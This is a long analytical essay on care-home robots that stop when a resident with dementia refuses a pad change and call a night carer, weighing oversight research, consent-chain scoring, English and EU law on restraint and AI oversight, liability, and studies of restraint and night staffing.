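Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, reviews a good deal of evidence on whether people can supervise machines. He collected 41 laws, guidelines and other documents about governments' use of algorithms. Twenty restrict decisions that a machine makes alone, 14 stress human discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human involvement. He concludes that none of these approaches reliably protects anyone. Training reduces people's tendency to defer to automated advice but does not remove it. London police who used live facial recognition judged its matches correct about three times as often as they were. People often make decisions worse when they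 overrule an algorithm. American judges, for instance, frequently detained defendants when a risk assessment had recommended release.

His second complaint is that a promise of human oversight makes a weak algorithm look safe enough to adopt and shifts responsibility from agency leaders and vendors to front-line staff. After a false facial-recognition match led Detroit police to arrest the wrong man, the companies behind the system and the police chief blamed the investigators, although the chief said the system was wrong 96% of the time.

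Much of Green's evidence is about people who check a machine's prediction, which he considers harder than predicting unaided. Once the robot has stopped, Maria isn't checking a prediction but looking at Anna and talking to her, as carers did before there were robots. So his findings count less against this handover than they first seem to.

They do count against other parts of the design. If the robot doesn't call, Maria may take its silence as a sign that Anna is fine and check on her less often. People also give more weight to whatever an algorithm shows them, so a message that mentions only the hours since the last pad change will push Maria towards changing the pad. A remote operator with a camera image and a button marked "continue" is in much the same position as the police officers in London.

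Green would put the main check before adoption. An agency would have to justify the algorithm in writing, with evidence that people can oversee it as planned, and the public would have to review and approve that justification. He writes about governments, though he thinks much of the argument applies elsewhere. On a smaller scale, a care home could run trial nights with extra staff, count how quickly carers reached the bedside and how many contested tasks ended without force, and present the figures to residents and relatives for review. If the figures were poor, having a carer on call would not justify starting to use the robots.

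### When consent passes through several machines

A home may use several machines that pass work to one another. Haklidir (2026), in *Consent Chain Degradation in Embodied Multi-Agent Systems*, argues that a person's consent gradually loses precision and validity as one autonomous machine delegates to another. Haklidir calls this consent chain degradation and gives four reasons why it is a particular problem with robots. Many physical acts are irreversible, consent gets older while the task waits, machines further down the chain lose the conditions that the person attached, and the original words are often vague, as in "the robot can help me in the kitchen".

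He proposes a score for deciding when a robot should ask again. Each of four factors runs from 0 to 1, and the weights in his healthcare example are:

score = 0.4 × irreversibility + 0.2 × time passed + 0.2 × length of chain + 0.2 × vagueness

In the example, a patient agrees to help with daily care from a nursing robot. The nursing robot asks a pharmacy robot to deliver a medicine, and the pharmacy robot asks a bedside robot to give it. Irreversibility is 0.6 and vagueness is 0.3. Three of the permitted eight hours have passed, which gives 0.375, and the chain has three of a maximum five steps, which gives 0.6. The total score is 0.495, which is above the limit of 0.45, so the robot has to ask the patient again. Moving a pillow scores 0.215, so the robot does it without asking again.

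These numbers are invented, and changing them can change what the robot does. If somebody rated the medicine's irreversibility at 0.4, the score would drop to 0.415 and the robot would go ahead without asking. Haklidir offers the formula as a way to structure a risk assessment, and he has not built the system. He also adds a firmer rule, which suits personal care better. Whatever the score, a robot must get consent directly from the person before an irreversible act, and he counts physical contact with a vulnerable person as irreversible.

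Suppose a carer asks Anna at 9 p.m. whether she would like to stay dry tonight, and she nods. The home's scheduling software turns the nod into a task, and at 3 a.m. a robot reaches for her blanket. Under the firmer rule, the nod does not permit the robot to touch her, so it has to ask first. If Anna cannot give a valid "yes", at that hour or any other, a human has to decide under the law on capacity. The message to Maria should follow the same rule. If it said "Anna agreed at 21:00", Maria might mistake the bedtime nod for consent to being touched at 3 a.m.

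Haklidir acknowledges that the framework doesn't yet cover the withdrawal of consent. This is a serious omission for contested tasks, because a push on the arm withdraws consent. If one robot holds Anna on her side while another cleans her, a push against either has to stop both. Sending a stop signal through a chain of machines fast enough remains an unsolved engineering problem.

### Restraint under English law

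In England and Wales, the *Mental Capacity Act 2005* governs care for people who lack capacity. Touching someone without consent, including to change a pad, can be a civil wrong or a crime. Section 5 protects a carer by treating her as if the person had been able to consent and had done so. For this protection, she must first take reasonable steps to find out whether the person lacks capacity for this decision. When she acts, she must reasonably believe that the person lacks it and that the act is in the person's best interests.

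According to the official notes to the *Mental Capacity Act*, section 5 protects carers from claims including battery and false imprisonment. The protection is meant to be usable in everyday care. The Legal Action Group (LAG), a British legal charity, says reasonable steps need not include a formal capacity assessment, so Maria doesn't have to do one at 3 a.m.

Section 6 of the *Mental Capacity Act* sets further conditions for restraining a person who lacks capacity. A carer restrains someone if she uses or threatens force to do something that the person resists, or if she restricts their freedom of movement, whether or not they resist. Holding Anna's wrists is restraint on both definitions. It is lawful only if Maria reasonably believes that it is necessary to prevent harm to Anna and it is proportionate to how likely and how serious that harm is. The Act's notes give the examples of pulling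 someone away from a road and fastening a seat belt.

Maria would struggle to meet these conditions on the night of the bruises. Anna's skin was healthy and the pad had been wet for about an hour, so Maria could have come back at four, probably with little harm. Maria had also not tried a warm cloth or asked about the hip. The answer might change if Anna had diarrhoea and an open sore, because waiting could lead to an infection. Holding one of her hands briefly while a colleague cleaned her might be proportionate. Pinning both wrists through the whole change while she screamed would be much harder to justify.

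Maria cannot meet the Act's conditions by saying that the robot handed her the task. The conditions depend on what she did to find out about Anna and what she reasonably believed when she took hold of her, not on who started the task or who called the carer. The robot's message can inform those beliefs. If it reports that the pad has been wet since 1:40 and that the skin was intact yesterday, those facts count against using force. The schedule is not a defence either, nor is an instruction from the manager to have everyone dry by morning.

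Even if Maria satisfies section 5 of the *Mental Capacity Act*, she is still liable for negligence, and valid advance decisions to refuse treatment still apply. The Act does not protect anyone who forces care on the man with the broken hip, because he has capacity.

The law is less clear if nobody is at the bedside. The Act protects a person who acts on reasonable beliefs, and a robot has no beliefs of the kind a court could examine. If Anna's robot had carried on despite her push, there would have been no carer in the room whose judgement could make the restraint lawful. If Anna's daughter pressed "continue" at home, she might count as the person using force, and she would have to judge through a camera whether that force was necessary and proportionate. English courts do not appear to have ruled on such a case.

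### European rules for the robot itself

The EU's rules bind the makers and users of robots in the EU. They don't apply in England, but a maker that sells in both markets would probably build one robot that meets the EU's rules.

Article 14 of the AI Act requires makers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, remain aware of the tendency to trust it too much, disregard or override its output, and stop it. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. These articles cover information and authority, two of the four things a responder needs. They set no staffing level, so a home might comply on paper even if its well-trained carer has only six minutes to respond.

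The power to override also needs care when the robot has decided to stop. An override usually protects people from a machine that is about to harm them. If Maria could override Anna's robot after it had let go, this would protect nobody, though it might keep the work on schedule. A designer can respect Article 14 without offering a "continue" button, since Maria can overrule the robot's decision by doing the change herself, face to face with Anna.

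These duties apply only to high-risk systems, and the Act does not list care robots as such. A robot can qualify through product law if its AI is the product or a safety component of it, EU rules such as those on medical devices or machinery cover the product, and those rules require an outside body to assess it. A robot can also qualify through its use. The list of sensitive uses includes recognising emotions from biometric data, so a robot that infers distress from Anna's face might be high-risk even if one that only registers pushes is not. A robot that washes or lifts people and relies on a learned refusal detector could well be high-risk, while a simple feeding arm that its maker is allowed to assess may not be.

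The AI Act's duties were due to begin in August 2026 for the listed uses and a year later for AI in regulated products, the likelier category for a care robot. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026 moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, respectively. Machinery law and the AI Act overlap, so the maker of a robot sold as a machine would also have to check which law sets its oversight duties.

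The Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027. As Haklidir reads it, makers must assess the dangers of people and robots sharing a space, but the robots need not check that those people have agreed to what the robots do. He finds the same omission in all four EU laws he examined, including the data-protection regulation and the revised directive on product liability. None of them deals with consent that passes from machine to machine.

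The 2014 edition of ISO 13482, an international safety standard, covers personal care robots that are not medical devices. ISO has since worked on a revision for service robots in general, so a maker needs to check which edition is in force. The standard deals with physical hazards such as dangerous contact, and Haklidir lists it among the standards that do not yet include consent checks. A robot that used only safe levels of force while changing a protesting woman could probably satisfy the 2014 edition.

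### What the home and the maker answer for

The home decides how many carers work at night, how many tasks the robots start and whether staff may leave a task undone. In England, the regulations for registered care providers require enough suitably qualified staff, and section 5 of the Mental Capacity Act does not excuse inadequate staffing. If Maria restrains Anna unlawfully because she had no time for anything else, her liability does not remove the home's. The manager could have foreseen the lack of time from the number of tasks and expected calls.

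The maker answers for how readily the robot stops, how well it detects refusals, and whether buyers are told about both. If the maker fixes the ratio of harm to cost in the calling rule and keeps it secret, it can hardly say that the home accepted the consequences. If the maker publishes the ratio and lets the home change it, a manager who raises the threshold to get fewer calls shifts most of the responsibility for the extra missed refusals to the home. The maker would still have to explain why it allowed a setting at which the robot ignores a clear push.

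The revised Product Liability Directive, which applies after harm has happened, extends the EU's liability rules for defective products to software and AI. Haklidir doubts that its idea of a defect fits harm that builds up gradually across several machines without a single malfunction. Anna's bruises raise a similar difficulty, because the robot that stopped, called a carer and waited had no obvious defect.

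Makers may also try to move responsibility by contract. A licence could say that whoever presses "accept" takes full responsibility for the resident. Pressing it at 3:07 commits Maria to deciding about the pad, but it can't fairly make her answerable for what the robot did at 3:02 or for the nine minutes she needed to reach the room. Elish describes a comparable case from 2015, when Tesla proposed that a car driving itself should change lanes only after the driver signed off with the turn signal. The company insisted that drivers were not giving up responsibility.

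### What the robot's log can prove

A log with the entries listed earlier can settle many of the factual disputes. If Maria says she did not know about the sore hip, the log can show whether the message mentioned the push on the left side, but not whether she read it. The time she pressed "accept" is weak evidence that she did.

A log that shows no refusals is even weaker evidence, because a robot that missed a refusal would have recorded an ordinary pad change. Only the raw readings, such as the force on the arm over time, would let someone else look for a refusal the software missed. Keeping those readings, and especially any video, makes the recording even more intrusive, and Haklidir points out that health or biometric data may trigger the stricter EU data-protection rules. Keeping force readings for a limited time seems a reasonable compromise, although they would not show a person turning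 their head away.

Maria's defence under sections 5 and 6 depends on her reasons, which only she can record. Soon afterwards, she should write down what harm she feared, what she tried first, how she held Anna and for how long. If she wrote only "pad changed, resident resistive", she would have almost no defence, however exact the robot's times were.

An ordinary robot log could also turn Maria into the moral crumple zone, because it records her actions to the second and leaves out the people who planned her shift. The log should therefore also include the stopping threshold in force, the software version, who last changed either, how many other calls were open at 3:07 and how many carers were on duty. Someone other than the home and the maker should also have a copy, since both may have reasons to prefer a shorter record. If Anna's daughter can read all of it, she can see that her mother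 pushed at 3:02, that the only carer on duty had two other calls open, and that a manager had approved that rota.

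## Does handing the task back reduce force or move it to the carer?

On one of Anna's nights in the care home, she let Maria change the pad by hand, and on the other Maria held her wrists. The robot had stopped and called Maria both times. A home can therefore use robots that never force anyone and still have carers who do. The fair comparison is between all the force residents experience when robots are in use, including force by carers, and the force they experienced when carers did every task themselves.

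The handover could make force more likely. Fourteen minutes pass between the push and Maria's arrival, and she finds a woman who is awake, wet and perhaps frightened. The task list shows the pad change as overdue. The robots have finished the changes that residents accept and left her the rest. In the earlier calculation, a carer who does everything meets a refusal in one task in ten, but with the robots, two thirds of the calls that bring Maria to a bedside are real refusals.

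Handing the task back could also make force less likely. Maria has only just arrived, and Anna has not pushed her away. Maria can try another way of changing the pad, or do it later. The robots have done about 52 tasks that night without calling her, which may leave her time to go slowly. A home that buys robots designed to stop has arguably accepted that some tasks will be delayed.

### How much force the robots would have to save

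Robots that stop at refusals still miss some of them, and the home has to count those against any reduction in force from the handover. In the same example of 60 tasks a night, residents refuse six, and the robots notice 5.4 of those refusals on average and carry on through the other 0.6. If carers working without robots would use force in one refused task out of five, they would force 1.2 tasks a night. If a missed refusal counts as forced care, the robots already account for half that number. To break even, Maria can use force in at most 0.6 of the 5.4 tasks handed to her, or 11%.

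| Share of refused tasks in which carers use force without robots | Forced tasks a night without robots | Highest share at which the home breaks even with robots |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.6 | 0% |
| 20% | 1.2 | 11% |
| 40% | 2.4 | 33% |

In the first home, the robots cannot reduce force overall. Even if Maria never used force again, the refusals they miss would equal all the force her colleagues used before. Someone who thinks a missed refusal is only half as bad as holding a person's wrists would accept up to 17% in the second home, but the handover could still help most where carers now use the most force.

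Residents may also refuse a robot more often than they refuse a person. If they refused it twice as often, the robots would miss 1.2 refusals a night, which would account for all the force in the second home. The shares in the table are invented because none of the studies below counts how often a refusal ends in force, though they do describe the conditions under which carers use it.

### What carers do when someone refuses

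Carers without robots already stop, leave and come back, so a home can allow this without buying one. In 2019 and early 2020, Backhouse and colleagues interviewed 12 care assistants from six care homes and 20 family carers, all in the East of England. They chose them from 50 volunteers to include people who met many refusals and people who met few. One care assistant described a man who sat wet in his chair and would not have let anyone change him "without extreme violence". The staff left him, though it upset them, and later it was fine. This is the closest real case to Anna's wet pad.

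The interviews also support bringing in a fresh face. A care assistant who could not get a resident up would fetch a colleague, often one who knew the resident well. A wife rang her neighbour when her husband was yelling, and he stopped as soon as someone from outside the home came in. Some care assistants worked in pairs in which only one of them talked, because two voices were too much for the resident. Maria is the fresh face when the robot calls her, but she is alone at night, so she can't work in a pair or fetch someone else if Anna refuses her too.

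Carers also changed what they offered. They gave a strip wash when a resident hated showers, let a beard grow, or accepted a jumper worn back to front. They considered whether incomplete care mattered, and often it didn't.

The carers used much of their skill in the minutes before care began. They checked the person's mood and withdrew if it was bad. One daughter had learned to get her mother ready for bed before she fell into a deep sleep, because her mother woke from it not knowing where she was. By the time a robot calls Maria, the chance to do this has passed. If the robot wakes Anna at 3 a.m. because a change is due, it may cause the refusal that it then calls Maria to deal with.

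Two of the family carers carried on when their mothers objected. One dressed her mother through her complaints unless they became "really forceful", and the other cut her mother's nails while her mother protested that it hurt. Backhouse and colleagues suggest that relatives with sole responsibility may feel pressure to finish. The care assistants, who could fetch colleagues, described nothing similar. This difference fits the view that carers use force when they are alone with a task, but the comparison is weak because, as the researchers point out, people who knowingly use bad methods were unlikely to volunteer or to mention them.

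In their 2025 review, Backhouse and colleagues mainly conclude that people with dementia accept care more readily when they trust the carer and feel safe. One way for a carer to earn that trust is to stop when asked, which favours the robot's stop. But they also advise carers to make a connection before mentioning the care, and to deal with pain or distress first. A responder comes because of the care, so if the message on Maria's phone is mostly about the pad, she will probably mention the pad first. She would do better to say hello and ask Anna what is wrong.

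Late arrival also does some harm. A home-care worker told the researchers that her lateness had unsettled the man she looked after and reduced his trust a little. His case is milder than Anna's because he had been expecting a visit.

The review also found evidence that people can become more likely to accept care because they feel compelled. Sixteen of its sources describe carers who persist, give firm commands, invoke an authority figure, or restrain the person by holding their hands, sedating them or continuing after a refusal. Backhouse and colleagues left this explanation out of their model to avoid recommending such methods. Some of the people they interviewed found the methods unacceptable, while others thought a firm command might be a last resort, and less restrictive than drugs or controlled restraint. Some said that pressure makes people less likely to accept care, or that it might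 work once but damage trust.

That last possibility matters most for the handover. If a carer holds Anna's wrists, the pad gets changed tonight, but Anna may push sooner and harder on later nights. The robot would detect those pushes and call whoever is on duty, who may not know why Anna has become so difficult. The home could then record a rising number of correctly handled refusals while its own carers were causing them.

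This evidence does not settle whether an overstretched carer can do what the review recommends. The review deliberately left out carers' time, training and workplace culture, and rated only six of its sources high for rigour. Its researchers expect care homes to lack the time for some of the methods.

### When nobody uses force and nobody washes her either

Permission to leave a task can also cause the opposite problem. In *Autonomy conquers all*, Gjellestad, Oksholm and colleagues (2022) interviewed 18 nurses who visited people with dementia at home in one Norwegian municipality, through three focus groups and three telephone interviews between December 2020 and April 2021. The nurses agreed that they should not and could not use coercion, and they feared that anyone they forced would not open the door to them again. Anna can't lock her carers out in the care home, so they never get that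 warning.

The nurses' patients often went without care. One woman had not showered for over a year, and getting her to wash her hands could take 45 minutes. The nurses said that helping someone who resists usually takes about that long. One nurse described a morning list of 15 patients, six of whom had dementia and resisted help. At 45 minutes each, those six would take four and a half hours, with nine patients still to see. Nurses rarely had time to go back later the same day, though many passed the task to the next shift.

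Nurses also still used force. Some said they had cleaned patients by force when they found them covered in faeces, because leaving them that way would have been wrong. Some mentioned giving a sedative before moving a resisting patient from chair to bed. They seldom documented these acts as coercion, although Norwegian law would count them as such.

Care stalled for months, apparently because the nurses believed that only the patient's general practitioner could authorise forced care, and the practitioners seldom did. Replies to the nurses' messages took at least an hour, and some messages got no reply. According to Gjellestad and colleagues, the law also allows nurses to take responsibility for such decisions, but these nurses did not think the responsibility was theirs. They usually didn't assess patients' capacity, because they thought it would make no difference to what they did. So they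 deferred equally to people who could understand the danger of going unwashed and people who could not.

The same thing could easily happen in a care home that uses robots. The robot passes the decision to Maria, she leaves a note for the day shift, and the day shift writes to the doctor. Each of them has acted correctly, but meanwhile Anna's skin breaks down. So a home has to count missed care as well as forced care, or it will treat a fall in force as a success even when residents are going without care they need.

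The nurses were women who had worked in home care for 19 years on average. Nursing advisers had picked them for the study, and they were describing their own conduct. Gjellestad and colleagues cite earlier research that found forced care to be common in home care, and were surprised to hear so little of it from these nurses.

### Too few staff, or fear of blame?

Maria's six minutes make short staffing the obvious explanation for the bruises. The nurses interviewed for *Nurses using physical restraints* (Lai, 2007) would have agreed. They were 22 registered nurses on four wards of a Hong Kong hospital, who met in focus groups in the summer of 2004, after the hospital had run a programme to reduce restraint. The restraints were belts, limb holders, mitts, lap tables and bedrails, which nurses used mainly to prevent falls and to stop patients pulling out tubes. Using them differs from holding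 someone still for a wash, but both override a person for the sake of their safety.

Nearly all the nurses said there were too few of them. One described a single nurse and one aide caring for more than 30 patients, while the hospital's managers reported eight nursing staff and four aides for a 64-bed ward. Lai thinks it does not matter which figure is accurate, since the nurses plainly felt overburdened. But she notes that earlier studies do not support their view that short staffing leads to restraint. One found more restraint where staffing was better, and a Japanese study found the same in nursing homes with intensive staffing. These findings do not necessarily mean that extra staff cause restraint, because homes with more confused or unsteady residents may employ more people.

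The nurses described the aftermath of a fall in most detail. The nurse has to examine the patient, call the doctor, arrange an X-ray, write a statement and ring the family, which takes an extra hour even when the fall is minor. One nurse had to rewrite her statement repeatedly until the managers were satisfied, and she lost sleep and cried over it. The hospital also had a target to cut falls by 10%. The nurses disliked tying patients down but said they would continue to do it. Nursing researchers call this kind of strain moral distress, which means believing one act is right but feeling obliged to do another.

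Fear of blame would work the same way with a wet pad. If managers ask about every overdue change and never about bruises, the safest thing for Maria is to change Anna even if Anna refuses. The robot's log could make this worse, since it records to the minute how long the pad has been wet. A moral crumple zone therefore does harm before anything has gone wrong, because a carer who expects to be blamed will protect herself first.

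A larger study from South Korea also points towards management. Cho and Min (2024), in *Use of physical restraints on older adults in South Korean nursing homes*, analysed questionnaires from 190 registered nurses in 62 homes with at least 100 beds. Of these nurses, 151 (79.5%) reported that restraints were used at least several times a year, and 32 of the 151 reported daily use. The nurses also rated their working conditions on 27 items, including support from managers, a say in how the home is run, and adequate staffing. Cho and Min used these ratings to sort the homes into three groups.

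| Working conditions in the home | Nurses | Nurses reporting restraint |
|---|---|---|
| Poor | 91 | 84 (92%) |
| Mixed | 53 | 33 (62%) |
| Better | 46 | 34 (74%) |

After adjusting for other features of the homes and nurses, the odds of restraint were about 90% lower in both the mixed and the better group than in the poor one. When most people answer yes, the odds fall by a larger proportion than the percentage answering yes, so Cho and Min's phrase "90.7% less restraint" does not mean that nine tenths fewer residents were restrained. The percentages still show a real gap between the poor group and the other two, but no further gain from mixed to better.

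The number of registered nurses made no detectable difference, but this is limited evidence against the staffing explanation. The score for working conditions included whether there were enough staff, so it reflects some of the effect of staffing. The nurses had also looked after an average of 79 residents each during their last shift, and at that level one more nurse may change little. The researchers had no data on the residents' health, and the same nurses rated the conditions and reported the restraint.

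On this evidence, extra staff alone would not stop Maria from holding people's wrists, and it would help if her manager supported her in leaving a pad unchanged until four. But she also needs time to try anything gentler, and the robots are supposed to free up that time.

### Do robots give carers time?

The best-known evidence linking robots to gentler care comes from Japan. *Robots and Labor in Nursing Homes* (Lee, Iizuka and Eggleston, 2024) found that homes' use of robots was associated with less restraint, fewer pressure ulcers and better staff retention. The researchers surveyed Japanese nursing homes in early 2020 and again in 2022, according to their brief for the Cato Institute, an American think tank. Some robots helped carers lift residents, some helped residents move about, and some monitored residents or helped them communicate. The link with restraint and pressure ulcers was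 strongest for monitoring robots. Homes with twice as many monitoring robots had about 3% more carers and nurses, or roughly 1.2 people. Robots that helped residents move about were associated with more falls.

The brief gives no figure for how much restraint fell, and a monitoring robot doesn't hand over contested tasks. A likely reason for the link is that a carer who gets an alert when a resident leaves the bed has less reason to tie him into it. If so, the finding is about bed restraints and is weak evidence of what happens when someone refuses a wash. Lee and colleagues' broader explanation is more useful here. They think robots take over physical work and leave carers more time for the parts that need human touch.

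Surveying the same homes twice, two years apart, makes it possible to compare each home with itself, which removes the effect of differences that stay the same, such as size or neighbourhood. If restraint fell more in homes that added robots than in those that didn't, the robots may be the cause, but so may anything else that changed in those homes over the same two years. A new manager might restrain residents less and also buy robots. The pandemic began between the surveys and may have affected homes with and without robots differently. Causation could also run the other way, if homes first solved their staffing problems and then had the energy to introduce robots. Lee and colleagues mostly write that robots are "associated with" better care, while the University of Notre Dame, where Lee works, reported that patients "benefited".

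A later paper, *Robots and labor in the service sector* (Eggleston, Iizuka and colleagues, 2026), comes closer to showing cause and effect, though for a different outcome, staffing. It uses a 2017 survey of about 860 Japanese nursing homes and differences in subsidies between prefectures. Some prefectures subsidised care robots, typically paying half the price up to 100,000 yen each, while others planned few subsidies or none. Homes don't choose their prefecture's budget, so if homes in prefectures with more generous subsidies have more staff, and the subsidies could have affected staffing only through the robots, the difference can be attributed to the robots.

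Suppose, to use invented numbers, that subsidies raise the share of homes with robots by 10 percentage points and that average staffing is 2.6% higher where subsidies exist. Only a tenth of homes adopted robots because of the subsidies, so dividing 2.6% by 0.10 gives an estimated 26% increase in staff for a home that adopts them. If staffing were 1% higher in the subsidised prefectures for an unrelated reason, the same division would make the estimate 10 percentage points too high. The researchers show that prefectures with and without subsidies looked similar beforehand, which makes such an error less likely. But the money came from a general fund for improving care and could have paid for other things too.

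The study found that robots made it easier to keep staff. According to *Robots Ease Elder Care Shortages Without Displacing Workers or Diminishing Care Quality*, a summary from Shorenstein APARC, the Stanford centre behind the study, adoption was associated with 28% more care workers and 39% more nurses. All of the growth was in staff on flexible, often part-time contracts. The University of Notre Dame reports that the earlier study also found less demand for experienced workers. A carer who stays gets to know Anna, but a new part-timer on duty at 3:16 may never have met her.

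*Can 'Robots Won't Save Japan' Save Robotics?* (2024) reviews James Wright's ethnography of robots in a Japanese care home, where handling and looking after the machines added to the carers' work. A lifting robot also left less room for the joking and gossip that usually go with moving someone from bed to chair. By contrast, *Robotic Care Equipment Improves Communication between Care Recipient and Caregiver*, a Japanese case study of transfer equipment, reports that with long-term use, carers spoke to the resident more often and both smiled more. Both accounts are probably right about the homes they describe. The case study's introduction also mentions that about half of the facilities with robotic care equipment do not seem to use it effectively.

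Anna's home gives a rough idea of whether robots would save carers enough time to handle refusals. At ten minutes a task, the 52 tasks that the robots finish without calling anyone would take nearly nine hours. One carer could hardly have done them all on top of her other work, so suppose Maria would have done half. The robots then save her about four hours and twenty minutes. If each of the 5.4 real refusals takes the 45 minutes that the Norwegian nurses needed, she spends about four of those hours on refusals, and false calls and looking after the robots take up the rest. She has barely enough time, provided that two residents don't refuse at once and the home doesn't give her another 20 residents because it now has robots.

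A carer who spends the saved time only on refusals also loses the chance to practise and build trust with willing residents, a loss the arithmetic leaves out. *Ethical Aspects of the Use of Social Robots in Elderly Care* (2025), a review, reports the concern that carers will lose hands-on practice as robots take over tasks. If robots did the rest of the care, Anna would see Maria mostly on nights when Maria had already refused the robot.

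### Taking the decision off one worker

Dutch law is meant to prevent a single carer from deciding alone to use force. The Care and Coercion Act (*Wet zorg en dwang*) has applied since 1 January 2020 to people with dementia or an intellectual disability. According to the Dutch social-policy site Sociaalweb, its principle is "no, unless". Professionals should avoid involuntary care and look for alternatives, and if they still decide on it for safety, they must follow a stepwise plan.

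Involuntary care is care that the person resists. The types listed in KNMT's *Wet zorg en dwang Stappenplan*, a leaflet from the dentists' association, include giving food, fluids or medicine, restricting movement, and supervision, including by technology in the home. A camera on Anna's robot could therefore itself be involuntary care if she objected to it. Sociaalweb's *Wet zorg en dwang Stappenplan* adds that for people who lack capacity, some measures, such as restricting freedom of movement, always need the step-by-step plan, even if the person doesn't resist and their representative agrees.

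The plan starts well before anybody takes hold of anyone. Dwang in de zorg's *Wet zorg en dwang Stappenplan* (2024) lists what the team has to discuss while care is still voluntary. They ask what serious harm threatens, how likely it is, what causes the behaviour, and whether something less drastic would do. The professional responsible for the person's care must go through the alternatives with at least one other expert. If they find none, the plan has five steps, according to a brochure from Dwang in de zorg:

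1. The team reconsiders the care plan and writes the involuntary care into it.
2. The team may extend the period for which it applies.
3. A second extension gives the team time to ask for outside advice.
4. A third extension is possible after that.
5. The team decides again on a fourth and every later extension.

Experts from other disciplines take part in the decisions, so force becomes harder to continue out of habit.

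Under such a plan, most decisions about Anna's care would be made on a weekday afternoon instead of at 3:16 a.m. After two or three refusals, the nurse responsible for her care would meet someone such as a physiotherapist. They might find the sore hip and prescribe pain relief before bed, or try a more absorbent pad so that nobody has to wake her. If her skin broke down and nothing else worked, they could agree that one carer may hold one of her hands while another cleans her, and for how many weeks. When the robot called Maria, she would know whether the plan allowed force. If it didn't, she would leave the pad unchanged except in an emergency, and she would not have to defend that decision alone.

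The Act has worked less well in practice than its design suggests. Its official evaluation also covered a sister law on compulsory psychiatric care. ActiZ and VGN (2023), the associations of care providers for older and disabled people, quote the evaluators' conclusion that both laws have largely failed to be accessible, workable and easy to introduce. In a letter to parliament published on Officiële bekendmakingen, the Dutch government's publications site, a minister reports that this first evaluation found no fall in the use of coercion. The minister does see small steps in the right direction and more awareness among carers, and cites one encouraging study since.

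The stepwise plan may still have an effect. A law that defines involuntary care broadly and makes staff record it will tend to raise the count at first, which could hide a real fall. But staff who face a burdensome procedure may also be tempted to call holding a wrist "support" and skip the forms, much as the Norwegian nurses seldom recorded their coercion. The government has been trying to reduce this burden. *Bestuurlijke afspraken uitvoering Wet zorg en dwang (Wzd) 2024* (Helder, 2023) sets out interim agreements with the sector until a revision of the law takes effect. The nurses' association, V&VN, was still commenting on the draft revision in May 2025 (*Internetconsultatie Wet zorg en dwang*, 2025).

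A care home with robots could usefully copy the meeting held before carers use force, and that meeting could be short. The robot's messages would help there because they show when a resident refuses care and during which movement. The least useful thing to copy would be a procedure so long that carers avoid starting it.

### When a handover would lower force

A home needs to know how much force its carers use before it can tell whether the robots reduce it. For a month before any robot arrives, staff could record whether each refused task ended with the resident agreeing, the task left undone, or somebody holding the resident. The record would be unreliable if staff feared punishment for what they reported. If staff rarely hold residents now, the home should probably not buy the robots to reduce force, because the refusals the robots miss would outweigh any force the handover prevents.

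Carers have to keep the time that the robots free. If a home adds robots and then removes a carer, or gives one a second corridor, it loses the time that was supposed to replace force. Someone else, such as a colleague from another floor or a nurse on call, also has to be able to take over when a resident refuses the responder. This works better if the resident knows them, so carers should keep doing some of the easy washes and changes themselves, including Anna's on the nights when she is in a good mood.

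Leaving a pad unchanged has to count as a normal result, and the task list should show it as "left, look in again at four", not "overdue". The Norwegian example shows why there also has to be a limit. If Anna's pad is still wet at the second visit, or her skin is red, Maria should call a nurse who will answer and can decide what to do.

When a person keeps refusing care at night, the night shift should stop attempting it. If Anna pushes the robot away three nights running, sending it a fourth time at 3 a.m. only creates another situation in which a carer may hold her wrists. A nurse and someone from another discipline should look for the cause during the day. Until they find it, a carer who knows Anna should change her at an hour when she is awake.

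## Who answers the robot's call at night in a care home?

On the better of Anna's two nights in the care home, Maria reached her 12 minutes after the robot's message, even though she was helping a man to the toilet when it arrived. A carer who had more residents or had fallen behind would take longer, leaving Anna awake in a wet pad for more time. How much longer depends on how many people work at night, how much they already have to do, and whether anyone can help them.

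### One carer for 52 residents

The most detailed figures come from Witten/Herdecke University's *The night in German care homes*, which describes a 2015 online survey of 276 people who worked night shifts in nursing homes. On average, each was responsible for 51.6 residents, 27.1 of whom had some form of dementia, and gave care to about 40 residents a night. They had to expect one incident per shift, and on every second shift some residents went without care. A quarter could rarely or never take a break. Anna's home, with one carer for 50 residents, is therefore ordinary by German standards.

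Mohr (2015), in *Pflege in Deutschland*, reports from the same survey that 8.7% of the carers looked after more than 100 people, and that there was usually no back-up service to call in a crisis. All the carers named continence care, the work Anna's robot would take over, as their most frequent task. Christel Bienstein, who led the study, calculated that a carer with 52 residents has 12 minutes per resident each night. That adds up to more than ten hours, which leaves no time to take a break or help someone who has fallen.

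The German nurses' association (DBfK) ran a larger survey in autumn 2023, with 814 answers to the questions on staffing. According to its report, *Die Situation im Nachtdienst in der Langzeitpflege*, nearly a fifth of respondents had been responsible for 80 or more people on their last night shift. They usually worked with a care assistant or alone, and rarely with a second registered nurse. One respondent wrote that if there are two emergencies, "you can only be at one". In both surveys, carers who had bad nights may have been more likely to respond, and the association campaigns for better staffing. Still, both surveys found that very few staff are available to help residents at night.

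Studies from other countries rarely count the night shift separately. *Staffing Levels in Ohio's Nursing Homes, Assisted Livings, and Memory Care Units* (Nelson, Bowblis and colleagues, 2024) used a 2021 survey in which nursing homes had 10.4 residents per direct care worker by day. The ratio was highest at night, but the paper gives no figure for it. *The Influence of Nursing Home, Ward, and Eldercare Workers* (Kyriakidis, Stevens and colleagues, 2021) covered 20 Danish homes in 2013 and 2014, where the number of residents per worker rose from 3.4 by day to 7.5 in the evening, before the night shift began. Hospitals can be as thinly staffed as German care homes. In interviews for *Understanding non-psychiatric nurses' experiences of caring for patients with mental-physical comorbidity* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026), some nurses at a hospital in Hangzhou described covering 50 to 70 patients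 at night, and one said she did so alone.

### How long people wait after pressing a button

Care homes already have call buttons, and researchers have timed how long staff take to answer them. For *Use of Notification and Communication Technology (Call Light Systems) in Nursing Homes* (2020), Ali and Li timed 201 calls with a stopwatch near the nurses' stations of a 300-bed public home in upstate New York. Carers took nine minutes on average to enter the room. Managers expected an answer within five, and staff missed that target about half the time. The researchers chose this home partly because residents and families had complained about slow answers, so other homes may do better. But they timed the calls around daytime meals, when each nursing assistant had 8 to 13 residents, far fewer than Maria's 50.

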